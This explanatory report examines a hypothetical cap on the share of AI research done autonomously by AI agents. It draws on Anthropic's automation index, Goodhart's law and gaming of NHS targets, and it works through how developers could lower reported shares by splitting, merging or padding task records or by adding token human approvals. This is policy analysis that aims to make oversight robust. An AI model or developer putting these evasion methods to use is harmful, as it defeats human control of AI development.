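# How AI developers could game a cap on the share of research done autonomously by AI

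## What a cap on autonomous AI research would count

A cap on autonomous AI research limits the percentage of a developer's AI research that AI systems may do without real human participation. The developers are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. These companies already use their models to help build the next ones. The extreme case would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human help. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), Anthropic has warned that the growing role of AI in AI development could speed up progress and also make increasingly capable systems harder for people to understand or control.

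A percentage cap would address that worry by keeping people involved in a fixed minimum share of the work. As of early November 2026, no known law or published proposal contains such a percentage, so the cap is hypothetical. Early versions of the parts it would need exist: a list of research tasks, a scale for rating how far AI has automated each one, and one company's figures for its own work.

### The work

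AI research, often called AI R&D, runs in a loop. A researcher has an idea, such as that a model will learn faster if its training data comes in a different order. Someone turns the idea into code, runs a small experiment, reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, change it or try it at a larger scale. If the idea keeps working, it goes into a training run, in which a large cluster of chips adjusts a model's internal numbers, often over weeks. Researchers described much the same cycle of hypothesis, experiments and results in interviews for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

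Those interviews also showed that hypotheses take much less time than implementation, though the researchers thought both crucial. When Epoch AI showed them sample tests in which an AI system had to implement or debug experiments, six of the eight predicted that an AI able to solve such problems alone would automate a substantial fraction of researchers' hours. A cap that counts tasks gives a decisive idea that took ten minutes the same weight as a week of debugging, while a cap that counts hours gives the idea almost no weight.

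Measuring the share of AI research done autonomously requires a list of the tasks that make up AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a first version. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks, which economists use to track automation. Its nearest match for an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", with 15 tasks. The first amounts to solving problems that involve computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the stages of the research cycle. For example, the "Run" category includes monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable.

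That last item is arguably operations rather than research, and a rule would have to explicitly include or exclude it. Engineering raises the same problem on a larger scale. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, engineering, which includes writing code and setting up infrastructure, is one of the two broad categories of work behind a frontier model. A cap that excluded it as mere support would miss much of what agents do. How finely the list divides tasks also matters. Epoch AI divided a task further whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and acknowledges that other levels of detail are possible.

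### Agents, and the line between autonomous and assisted

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that works towards a given goal in many steps. It can write and run code, start experiments, read the output and decide what to do next without a person prompting each step. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research or engineering at any given moment on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. Some agents work back and forth with an employee, while others run on their own for long stretches.

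A research task counts against the cap if it is autonomous, meaning that an AI agent carries it from instruction to accepted result without a human decision that could have changed the result. Assisted tasks, in which a human uses AI help but makes or checks decisions that shape the result, do not count against the cap.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test the idea about the order of training data. The agent writes the code, launches twenty small training runs, compares them and recommends the new order, which then goes into the training recipe for the next model. The task is assisted if a researcher read the comparison, had time to question it and could have refused the change, even though the agent wrote all the code. It is autonomous if the change was made on the agent's recommendation alone, or if someone approved it without reading the comparison.

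The definition does not count giving the instruction as participation. If it did, almost no task would be autonomous, since a person usually sets an agent going at some point. Participation depends on what the person could have done, so a researcher who studies a result properly and accepts it unchanged has taken part in the task. This is fair to careful reviewers, but it makes auditing hard, because a log can show when someone approved a result but seldom whether that person was able to reject it.

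A cap could limit autonomous tasks to 25% of a developer's AI research tasks in any calendar month. Its drafters would still have to decide which work counts as research, what counts as one task, and who judges whether a task was autonomous.

### The nearest proposals

The closest thing to a cap in public debate is a red line that international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested in 2024. As *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes it, an AI system would cross the line if it could improve itself, or a different system, without "explicit human approval and assistance". This amounts to a cap of zero percent on one kind of work. Because the line requires assistance as well as approval, a human signing off at the end would not be enough. But the paper also notes that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. A percentage cap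 would have the same problem, because every task counted as assisted depends on a claim that a human made a real decision.

A legislator could instead require a minimum level of human involvement. If every task is either autonomous or assisted, requiring at least 75% of the work to be assisted is the same as capping autonomous work at 25%. The two rules differ if the minimum is measured in another unit, such as staff hours per project. A developer could then meet the minimum by having people sit in on the work without deciding anything.

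Other proposals involve transparency or new tools. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that frontier companies publish information about trends and risks in AI R&D automation, and that Congress require them to be transparent about how they manage those risks. In his newsletter, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 statement signed by roughly 1,337 employees of AI companies, including senior staff at most of the leading Western laboratories. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A cap could be one such means, though the passage Clark quotes contains no figure.

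*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that outsiders' knowledge of AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Any cap written today would start from numbers that the regulated companies produce about themselves.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic published the most detailed such numbers on 17 September 2026, in three sets of measurements: how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first set, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, is the closest existing measure to the count that a cap would require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states the aim of giving the public, third parties and governments a better view of the pace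 of development. Anthropic did not propose the index as a basis for a limit.

The index borrows a scale of automation levels, or ALs, from Epoch AI's task list. The table paraphrases Epoch AI's wording for each level.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing to the task |
| AL1 | Marginal | People work as before; AI is occasionally handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
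| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

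At AL2, an engineer might watch the charts during a training run while an AI tool flags odd readings. At AL4, an agent might watch the run overnight, diagnose a fault and restart the run from an earlier point, while the engineer follows its reports and steps in when something looks wrong.

The definition of AL5, the top level of the scale, is not quite settled. Epoch AI's version allows for "little" human involvement, whereas Raj describes the level in Anthropic's index as full autonomy without a human in the loop. Mint's account goes further, with an AI system at AL5 identifying a problem, working out what to do about it, and developing, testing and deploying a solution. A task in which someone glanced once at the output could therefore be AL5 under the looser wording and AL4 under the stricter one.

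The cap's definition of an autonomous task falls between AL4 and AL5. It is broader than AL5 as Mint describes it, because the agent need not find its own problem. It includes AL4 tasks only if the supervisor never had a real chance to alter the outcome. A drafter who adopted the scale instead would have to choose the level at which tasks start to count toward the cap, and that choice could change the reported share by tens of percentage points.

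To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records for July 2026, including Slack messages and other documents. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company sorted these tasks into a multilevel tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks and how much the AI contributed. A separate instance of Claude assigned the automation levels.

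On the index, 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic found no measured subset of the work in which Claude operated fully autonomously. That leaves more than 64% of the work at AL3, where a person still makes the decisions, and less than 10% at AL2 or below.

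The jump from under 1% to 26% took six months. A firm whose figures rise that fast could far exceed a cap between annual reports, which is a reason to apply the cap to each month or quarter.

The figures may be unreliable because Claude did much of the work under study, gathered the evidence about it and then graded it. A separate judge catches some errors, but it is a copy of the same model and may well miss the same things. The records can also mislead. If a researcher talks a colleague out of an experiment over lunch, Slack has no record of the decision, and the task will look more autonomous than it was. A quick "looks good" in a chat channel makes a task look less autonomous than it was. These errors may be small and may partly cancel out, but nobody outside the company can yet check. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the measures as prototypes, and that comparing laboratories would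 require a common method and independent verification. Engadget reports that Anthropic thinks any frontier developer could reproduce the index with its own data and have a third party validate it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided a partial outside check on 5 November 2026, after examining Anthropic's internal research work for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remain in control and much of the speed-up comes from their use of AI as a research assistant, although it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important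 contributions to model training on its own.

This is consistent with an index that shows a great deal of AL3 and AL4 work and none at AL5, but it is not a full audit. According to the redaction note at the head of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

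A cap on autonomous research would not restrict AI speedups that leave people making the decisions. METR estimated that Anthropic had made roughly two years' worth of progress, at the historical rate, in a single year, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Such self-reports deserve caution, but speedups with people still in charge can evidently be large. A cap on autonomous work protects human participation, and it slows research only to the extent that participation takes time.

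### The arithmetic, with an example firm

Let A be the number of autonomous tasks in a period and H the number of assisted tasks. Then:

reported share = A / (A + H)

H also includes the few tasks that people still do with no AI help, so A + H covers all the research work. The share is called "reported" because it uses the developer's own declared counts of A and H. The true share is the value an informed outsider would get for the same fraction by applying the rule's purpose to all the work. If the developer is honest and careful, the two shares agree, apart from ordinary mistakes.

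A hypothetical firm completes 1,000 research tasks each month. AI agents carry out 400 of them autonomously, and people take a real part in the other 600. The firm's true share of autonomous research is 40%. A new rule caps that share at 25%.

The firm can comply honestly by bringing people into some of its autonomous tasks, turning those into assisted tasks, by dropping some autonomous tasks, or by doing a mixture of the two. The table shows how many tasks each option involves.

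| What the firm does | Autonomous | Assisted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Gives people a real part in 150 autonomous tasks | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Drops 200 autonomous tasks | 200 | 600 | 800 | 25% |
| Gives people a real part in 75 and drops 100 | 225 | 675 | 900 | 25% |

The firm must drop more tasks than it would have to convert, because each dropped task also shrinks the total. If it dropped only 150, it would have 250 autonomous tasks out of 850, or about 29%, which is still over the cap. In general, if A of the firm's N tasks are autonomous and the cap is c, it must either convert A − cN tasks (here 400 − 250 = 150) or drop (A − cN) / (1 − c) tasks (here 150 / 0.75 = 200).

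Dropping 200 tasks cuts the firm's monthly output, counted in tasks, by a fifth. Conversion keeps the output, but skilled staff must understand 150 more pieces of work each month well enough to change them. Their attention already appears to be scarce. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports from an Anthropic study that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The same study also measured work in hours, and found that in March 2026 the combined working hours of Anthropic's agents exceeded those of its human staff for the first time. The example firm's 40% is a share of tasks, and its share of hours or of computing power could be quite different.

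It would be easier for the firm to change the report without changing the work. Suppose it reports a share of 25% while agents still carry out 400 of the same 1,000 tasks alone. The true share is still 40%, and the gap of 15 percentage points comes from gaming. Gaming here means lowering the reported share without a matching fall in autonomous work, whether or not the firm breaks the wording of the rule. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

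## Why a numerical limit invites gaming

### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern said

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 conference in Sydney, where Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had targeted certain measures of the money supply because those measures had moved predictably with the rest of the economy. The relationships then broke down most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart later said he had meant the line humorously.

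*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the patterns the law concerns are real rather than coincidental, but depend heavily on the institutions of the period the data come from. The grades in Anthropic's index have the same dependence, because they rest largely on messages that employees wrote for each other when no legal limit depended on them. Under a cap, the same employees would know that their messages helped determine whether the company had complied. A drafter who had used the 2026 figures to set the cap would be relying on habits that the cap itself had changed.

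The American psychologist Campbell argued in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979) that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, some US police forces faced pressure over the proportion of crimes they solved. They made the figure unreliable by putting off recording complaints until they had solved them. They also distorted sentencing by helping burglars get lighter sentences for confessing to extra unsolved burglaries, probably including some the burglars had not committed.

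Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. Anthropic's index is currently in the same position as the census. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

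The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is stronger than Goodhart's "tend to", and probably too strong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pursuing a measure depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Pushing the measure too far stops advancing the goal in the paper's weak form of the law, and harms the goal in the strong form. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

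A few research tasks may well matter far more than the rest, but a count of tasks treats them all equally. A corrected chart and a change to the next model's training recipe each count as one task. A firm could lower its reported share of autonomous AI research by assigning people to hundreds of small tasks and taking them off a few large ones. It could end up with less human control than before the cap.

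### Four ways the link can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between a goal and the measure used to track it. For a cap, the goal is real human participation in AI research, and the measure is the reported share done autonomously by AI.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. Nobody will grade every task correctly, so a reported share equals the true share plus some noise, and a report low enough to pass is more likely than average to contain a helpful error. Suppose that across many monthly reports the true shares average 30%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that honest grading errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If both follow a normal distribution, a firm that reports exactly 25% has an expected true share of

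30 + (16 / (16 + 9)) × (25 − 30) = 26.8%

where 16 and 9 are the squares of the two standard deviations. Nobody has cheated. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction to anyone who knows the size of the errors. Here the regulator would have to lower the limit on reports to about 22%, so that a report at the limit implied an expected true share of 25%. That costs honest firms about three points of room. It also corrects only the average, and individual reports will still be wrong in both directions.

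A firm can also exploit the noise. If it grades a month's work by three defensible methods with independent errors of the same size and submits the lowest result, its report will on average be about 2.5 points below the true share, even if every grade is honest.

In extremal Goodhart, pressure on a measure moves a system outside the range in which anyone observed the link between the measure and its target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for. Similarly, an approval probably means that the supervisor understood the result if they oversee four agents, but it may mean very little if they oversee four hundred. Suppose a firm's output grows from 1,000 tasks a month to 10,000 while its staff stays the same size. To keep reporting that 25% of its research is autonomous, it must show a human part in 7,500 tasks instead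 of 750, so each gets a tenth of the attention. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. A regulator who studied only today's laboratories would have no data from the range where approvals stop showing that anyone understood the work.

Causal Goodhart results from the regulator's own intervention. Normally a reviewer studies a result, forms a view and then signs, so a signature is evidence of study. If a rule demands signatures, firms can produce them without the study. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which does not improve their learning. They add that the link between signing and studying can break even if the regulator has misunderstood nothing. Staff told to sign everything by Friday will do so, and may sincerely believe that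 they are providing oversight.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor with goals of its own. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive gives the other party a reason to care about the regulator's measure, in addition to its existing goals. That party then looks for something it can change that affects the measure and that the regulator had assumed was fixed. For example, engineers normally divide their work into tasks in whatever way is convenient, and a regulator might reasonably treat that division as fixed, but under a cap the developer could change it to lower the reported share.

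Only the adversarial variant involves anyone working against the purpose of the rule, so a gap between the reported share and the true share does not prove evasion. A regulator that punishes every gap will punish firms for noise in the measurement. But looking only for evasion would miss a firm that complies sincerely and still loses control of its research.

### Many quick reviews or fewer good ones

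Economists can explain more exactly why a count of reviewed tasks would lower the quality of review. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who pays a worker for a job with several parts, only some of which are easy to measure. The worker has limited attention, and the burden of the job depends on the total attention the worker gives to all its parts. If the employer pays more for one part, the worker moves attention to it from the others.

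Their main illustration is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. The model supports the opponents' view where those other aims are hard to measure. The harder it is to measure performance in competing activities, the weaker the case for rewarding the one that is easy to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage, even when one activity can be measured well.

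A log records how much of an agent's work people review, but mostly not how well they review it. The example firm needs people to take part in 150 more tasks a month. That takes 600 hours, or roughly four full-time employees, if they spend four hours on each task, and 50 hours if they spend twenty minutes. The reported share is 25% either way, but the shorter reviews free 550 hours of skilled time for research. Reviewers will hurry without being ordered to if the firm notices when they fall behind on the count but not when they miss something.

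One answer is to put only mild pressure on the count, which is the best policy in the model when quality is hard to measure, but firms may then ignore the cap. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A firm could employ reviewers on fixed salaries with no stake in how many tasks they clear, but they would cost money, and managers could still defeat the arrangement by hiring too few. The formal results concern a worker whose pay rises smoothly with measured output, whereas a cap is a single threshold for a whole company, so only the general argument about attention applies here.

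### Evidence from English health targets

The best-documented case of gaming under strong numerical targets comes from hospitals and ambulances in England's National Health Service. From 2001 to 2005 the British government gave each of the service's organisations, known as trusts, an annual rating from zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, mostly for waiting times. The government published the ratings, and chief executives of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs.

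*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how English ambulance trusts responded to a target of reaching 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses tails off unevenly on both sides of the eight-minute mark. Inspectors found that a third of trusts had "corrected" their times. The paper shows one case with a spike at eight minutes and a shortage just after it, probably because staff had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. Trusts also differed in which calls they counted as life-threatening, from fewer than 10% of emergency calls to more than 50%. A developer could similarly change the share of research done autonomously by AI by changing what it counts as research.

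Hospital emergency departments had to see patients within four hours. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals widely brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. The surveys did not measure how performance in that period differed from performance at ordinary times. A separate survey of patients also casts doubt on the official figures. For 2004/05, the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported being seen that fast. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but 19 points is a large gap for faulty memory alone to explain.

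The table compares other responses with how developers might respond to a cap. The right-hand column is an analogy, and there is no evidence that any AI developer has done these things.

| Health target | What some providers did | Possible counterpart under a cap |
|---|---|---|
| See emergency patients within four hours | Kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time | Leave agents' results formally "unfinished" until a month with room under the cap |
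| Offer a family doctor's appointment within 48 hours | Refused to book appointments further ahead | Refuse to open a task record until a reviewer is free |
| Shorten the wait for a first eye appointment | Cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target | Take reviewers off work that the cap does not count |

In the most serious case, at least 25 eye clinic patients lost their sight over two years while the hospital met its target. The target damaged the care as well as the statistics, which makes this a clear example of Campbell's second claim.

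Central government could see none of this in the headline figures. Bevan and Hood list four situations that look the same when a trust reports success: everything was fine, the measured work improved at the expense of the unmeasured work, the trust met the target in a way that defeated its purpose, or the trust missed it and hid the failure. A regulator who receives a report that AI did 25% of a developer's research autonomously would face the same four possibilities. No one systematically audited the English data, so the overall amount of gaming remains unknown. The studies Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the trusts they covered.

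The targets nevertheless brought improvement that probably wasn't just the result of gaming. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Patients were also more satisfied. Of the 17 ambulance trusts with comparable data, one met the eight-minute target in the year to March 2000 and 14 did five years later. Wales had the same ambulance target but no star ratings, and performance there stayed at about 50%. Auditors who checked data at 55 trusts found errors, but not enough to undermine the national trends.

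Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, found that England was the only UK country to meet the ambulance target, and they credit the threat to managers' reputations. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan also argues that the targets brought real improvements in care. He helped develop the star ratings, so he has a stake in the verdict, but he also documented the gaming. The comparison with Wales is weakened because it relies partly on English response times, which some trusts had altered.

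Strong consequences seem to have produced both the improvement and the gaming. A weak cap might avoid gaming only because it led nobody to change anything. The record of waiting-time targets in health care is also more encouraging than it should be for AI, because a shorter wait is good in itself and millions of patients can say whether they had one. The reported share of autonomous research matters only as a measure of human control, and nobody outside the company experiences a careless review.

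### The pressure on a developer

No company has worked under a cap on autonomous research, so the case for expecting gaming rests on incentives. To comply honestly, the example firm would have to give up output or skilled time, but it could change its records with almost no loss. Research speed is very important to a company whose products fall behind when a rival releases a better model.

Competition makes this worse, because each firm sees only its rivals' reported shares. Suppose two developers both report 25%, and one keeps improving its models faster. The slower firm cannot tell whether its rival has better ideas or is undercounting the research done by AI. Its researchers will tell managers that the rival must be cheating, and some managers will believe them. Bevan and Hood describe a similar process in public services, in which honest organisations learn that honesty puts them at a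 disadvantage and begin to game as well. They also observe that many who game a target broadly share its aims. A developer could sincerely favour human oversight and still look for a way to count it that keeps the reported AI share under the cap.

A threshold also affects firms well below it. A developer with a true share of 10% has no reason under the rule to stay there and could let it rise to 25%. If the regulator tends to tighten the cap whenever firms meet it easily, reporting a low share also becomes risky. Soviet factory directors faced this problem with production plans. The economist Alec Nove, whom Bevan and Hood quote, observed that a wise director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

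Reports just under a cap are weaker evidence of gaming than the ambulance spike was, because a developer can stay under a cap honestly. A research manager can watch the monthly count and hold back some autonomous tasks in the last week, whereas an ambulance crew in traffic cannot choose to arrive after seven minutes and fifty seconds. An auditor who sees reports cluster at 24% has a reason to look at the underlying tasks, but has not yet found anything wrong.

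### Gaming, honest reorganisation and false reporting

A firm complies honestly with a cap if its autonomous work falls in line with the share it reports and its statements are true. It games the cap if the reported share falls and the work does not, even if all its statements are true. False reporting is gaming through statements that the firm knows to be untrue, and it would normally justify the heaviest penalties. Motive does not distinguish compliance from gaming, because a cap is meant to make firms change how they work, and honest firms also reorganise because of it.

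Real cases will be borderline. According to Bevan and Hood, there were strong allegations that some ambulance trusts met their target by moving depots from the countryside into towns. More patients got an ambulance within eight minutes, but rural patients waited longer. A developer could similarly move its reviewers from a few long training projects to many short experiments. People would then take part in more tasks, and the developer's report would be accurate. If every task counts equally, this is honest reorganisation, but an outsider who gave more weight to consequential tasks might find that autonomous work had grown. The judgment depends on whether the cap is meant to keep people involved in a certain number of decisions or in the important ones, and its drafters would have to specify which.

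Gaming is hard to distinguish from compliance when a firm adds a small amount of real human participation. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* points out that the first vehicle to arrive satisfied the eight-minute target, even if it was a motorbike and the patient needed transport to hospital. The motorbike was still of some use, since its rider could begin treatment. A developer could similarly redesign its agents so that each one pauses once per task and asks a researcher to choose between two settings. Because the choice could change the result, the task would meet the wording of the definition of "assisted". The firm has brought a person into the research if the settings determine what the experiment tests, but it has gamed the cap if they are nearly interchangeable. An auditor could replay a sample of tasks with the other setting and see how often anything important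 changed, though this would take extra computing time.

When a firm reports a false number, it is usually hard to establish what the firm knew. Government auditors found that nine English NHS trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the changes came from junior staff who followed an established but incorrect procedure, and others looked deliberate. Suppose a developer's tracking software marks a task as assisted, rather than autonomous, whenever an employee opens its results page. At first this is a mistake. In the third month, an engineer messages her manager that people open the pages without reading them. The manager promises to look into it, but the firm's next report goes out uncorrected. Nobody has altered a record, but the firm now has reason to know that its number is wrong. The engineer's dated message would be the best evidence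 of when the mistake became a false report, but an auditor with access only to the task records would not see it.

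## Checking the unit of count: split, merged and padded tasks

A developer can lower its reported share without lying about any task, because the share depends on how it divides work into tasks. An engineer might record "fix the data loader and rerun the test" as one task or as two, and either record would be true. The example firm can lower its reported share from 40% to the 25% cap this way while its agents still do all 400 autonomous tasks.

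### From 40% to 25% on paper

The firm could split each of its 600 assisted tasks in two, for instance by recording the planning of an experiment and the reading of its results as separate tasks. It could merge its autonomous tasks in pairs, for instance by recording a bug fix and the test that confirms it as one task. Or it could pad the total with 600 trivial tasks for people, such as choosing the title of a chart.

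| What the firm does to its records | Autonomous | Assisted | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Splits every assisted task in two | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 25% |
| Merges all autonomous tasks in pairs | 200 | 600 | 800 | 25% |
| Adds 600 trivial human tasks | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 25% |
| Merges 300 autonomous tasks in pairs and splits 150 assisted tasks in two | 250 | 750 | 1,000 | 25% |

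The bottom row should worry an auditor most, because its figures are identical to those of a firm that gives people a real part in 150 tasks that had been autonomous.

To find how much splitting a firm needs in general, let k be the average number of records it makes from each assisted task. The reported share must not exceed the cap c:

A / (A + kH) ≤ c

Multiplying out gives A(1 − c) ≤ ckH, and therefore

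k ≥ A(1 − c) / (cH)

For the example firm, k must be at least (400 × 0.75) / (0.25 × 600) = 2. If the firm relies on merging alone, the same formula gives the number of autonomous tasks it must put into each record. If it splits assisted tasks and merges autonomous ones, the two factors multiply, so their product only has to reach 2. In the bottom row, the firm makes 1.25 records from each assisted task on average and puts 1.6 autonomous tasks into each record.

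The required factor grows quickly with the true share. A firm whose agents do 90% of its tasks autonomously would have to split each assisted task into 27 records to report 25%, which even a careless auditor would notice. A firm with a true share of 27% needs a factor of only 1.11, which an auditor could mistake for a change in habits. Splitting is therefore most useful to firms slightly over the cap.

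To meet the cap by padding, a firm must add A/c − (A + H) tasks, which is 1,600 − 1,000 = 600 for the example firm. At five minutes each, these take 50 hours a month. Complying honestly by reviewing 150 tasks for four hours each would take 600 hours.

### One long run in short pieces

A firm can also split up its autonomous work. Suppose an agent works for forty hours on a training method, and the firm makes it stop every eight hours until an employee presses "continue". If the click counts as review under the rule, one autonomous task becomes five assisted ones. This lowers the number of autonomous tasks and raises the total, so the firm needs to split only 75 of its 400 autonomous tasks to report a share of 25%, with 325 autonomous tasks and 975 assisted ones. Whether a click should count as review is a separate problem, but splitting tasks multiplies whatever credit the firm gets for it.

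A cap might instead define autonomous work by time, for example as more than eight hours of agent work without a human step. A developer could then keep the forty-hour run out of the autonomous count by having a person click a button every seven hours.

US law has dealt with a similar trick since the 1980s. Banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in one day. A customer who wants to avoid a report can deposit $9,900 on each of three days. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, explains that the bank need not add up deposits from different days. It adds that the customer still commits the crime of structuring if the aim was to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum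 of five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

Congress created the offence in 1986, after several appeal courts had held that such schemes were not crimes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, defendants then argued that they had not known it was illegal to divide their deposits. The Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), and prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Congress changed the law the same year, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report.

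The drafters of a cap could copy both parts of this approach by requiring a firm to add up all the work an agent does towards one goal, regardless of pauses, and separately prohibiting it from dividing work to lower the reported share. A mechanical rule for adding up work is easier to apply, but firms will find ways around it, as the three-day depositor did. The prohibition would cover those workarounds, but enforcing it requires evidence of what people intended.

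TIGTA found that US tax investigators had skipped that evidence, seizing money mainly because of deposit patterns and in most cases interviewing the owners only afterwards. The government took $17.1 million in 231 cases in which the money came from legal sources. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no sign that investigators had considered them. According to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*, the money was legally obtained in 91% of the 278 sampled investigations where the source could be established. Some of those owners may still have broken the law, since structuring legal money is also an offence, but a pattern of deposits could not show whether they had.

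Engineers have ordinary reasons to interrupt a long run, such as saving progress, limiting costs or reducing the work they must redo after a failure. An auditor who finds runs that pause every seven hours should ask who chose the interval, when and why, before anyone proposes a penalty.

### When several records describe one task

A rule against splitting needs a test for whether several records belong together, and European environmental law has had to develop one. An EU directive requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approval, but lets member states set thresholds for some types of project. Ireland, for example, exempted peat extraction on less than 50 hectares.

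The leading case is *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. The European Commission brought the case and pointed to a bog at Clonfinane in County Tipperary. Peat extraction began there in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so nobody had to assess it. When someone raised the question in 1996, it covered more than 50. The Commission added that no peat project in Ireland had ever led to an assessment. Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds by dividing projects.

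The court ruled against Ireland. It held that a state that uses size as its only criterion must also make sure developers cannot defeat the law by splitting projects. It also held that the Commission did not have to wait for harm before challenging a defective rule. By the same reasoning, a cap that counts tasks without any rule for combining them would be defective even before a developer exploited it.

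Ireland's forestry rules already contained a partial remedy. Their 70-hectare threshold included any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The Commission objected that several developers who each stayed under 70 hectares could still plant an entire conservation area. A cap could similarly add up related tasks over a quarter, but it would have to group them by project rather than by team, because a firm can easily spread one project over several teams.

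The CJEU has applied the principle in later cases, and the European Commission's *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022) covers rulings on it up to that year. In one, the court held that a power line more than 15 kilometres long needs an assessment even if less than 15 kilometres of it lies in any one country.

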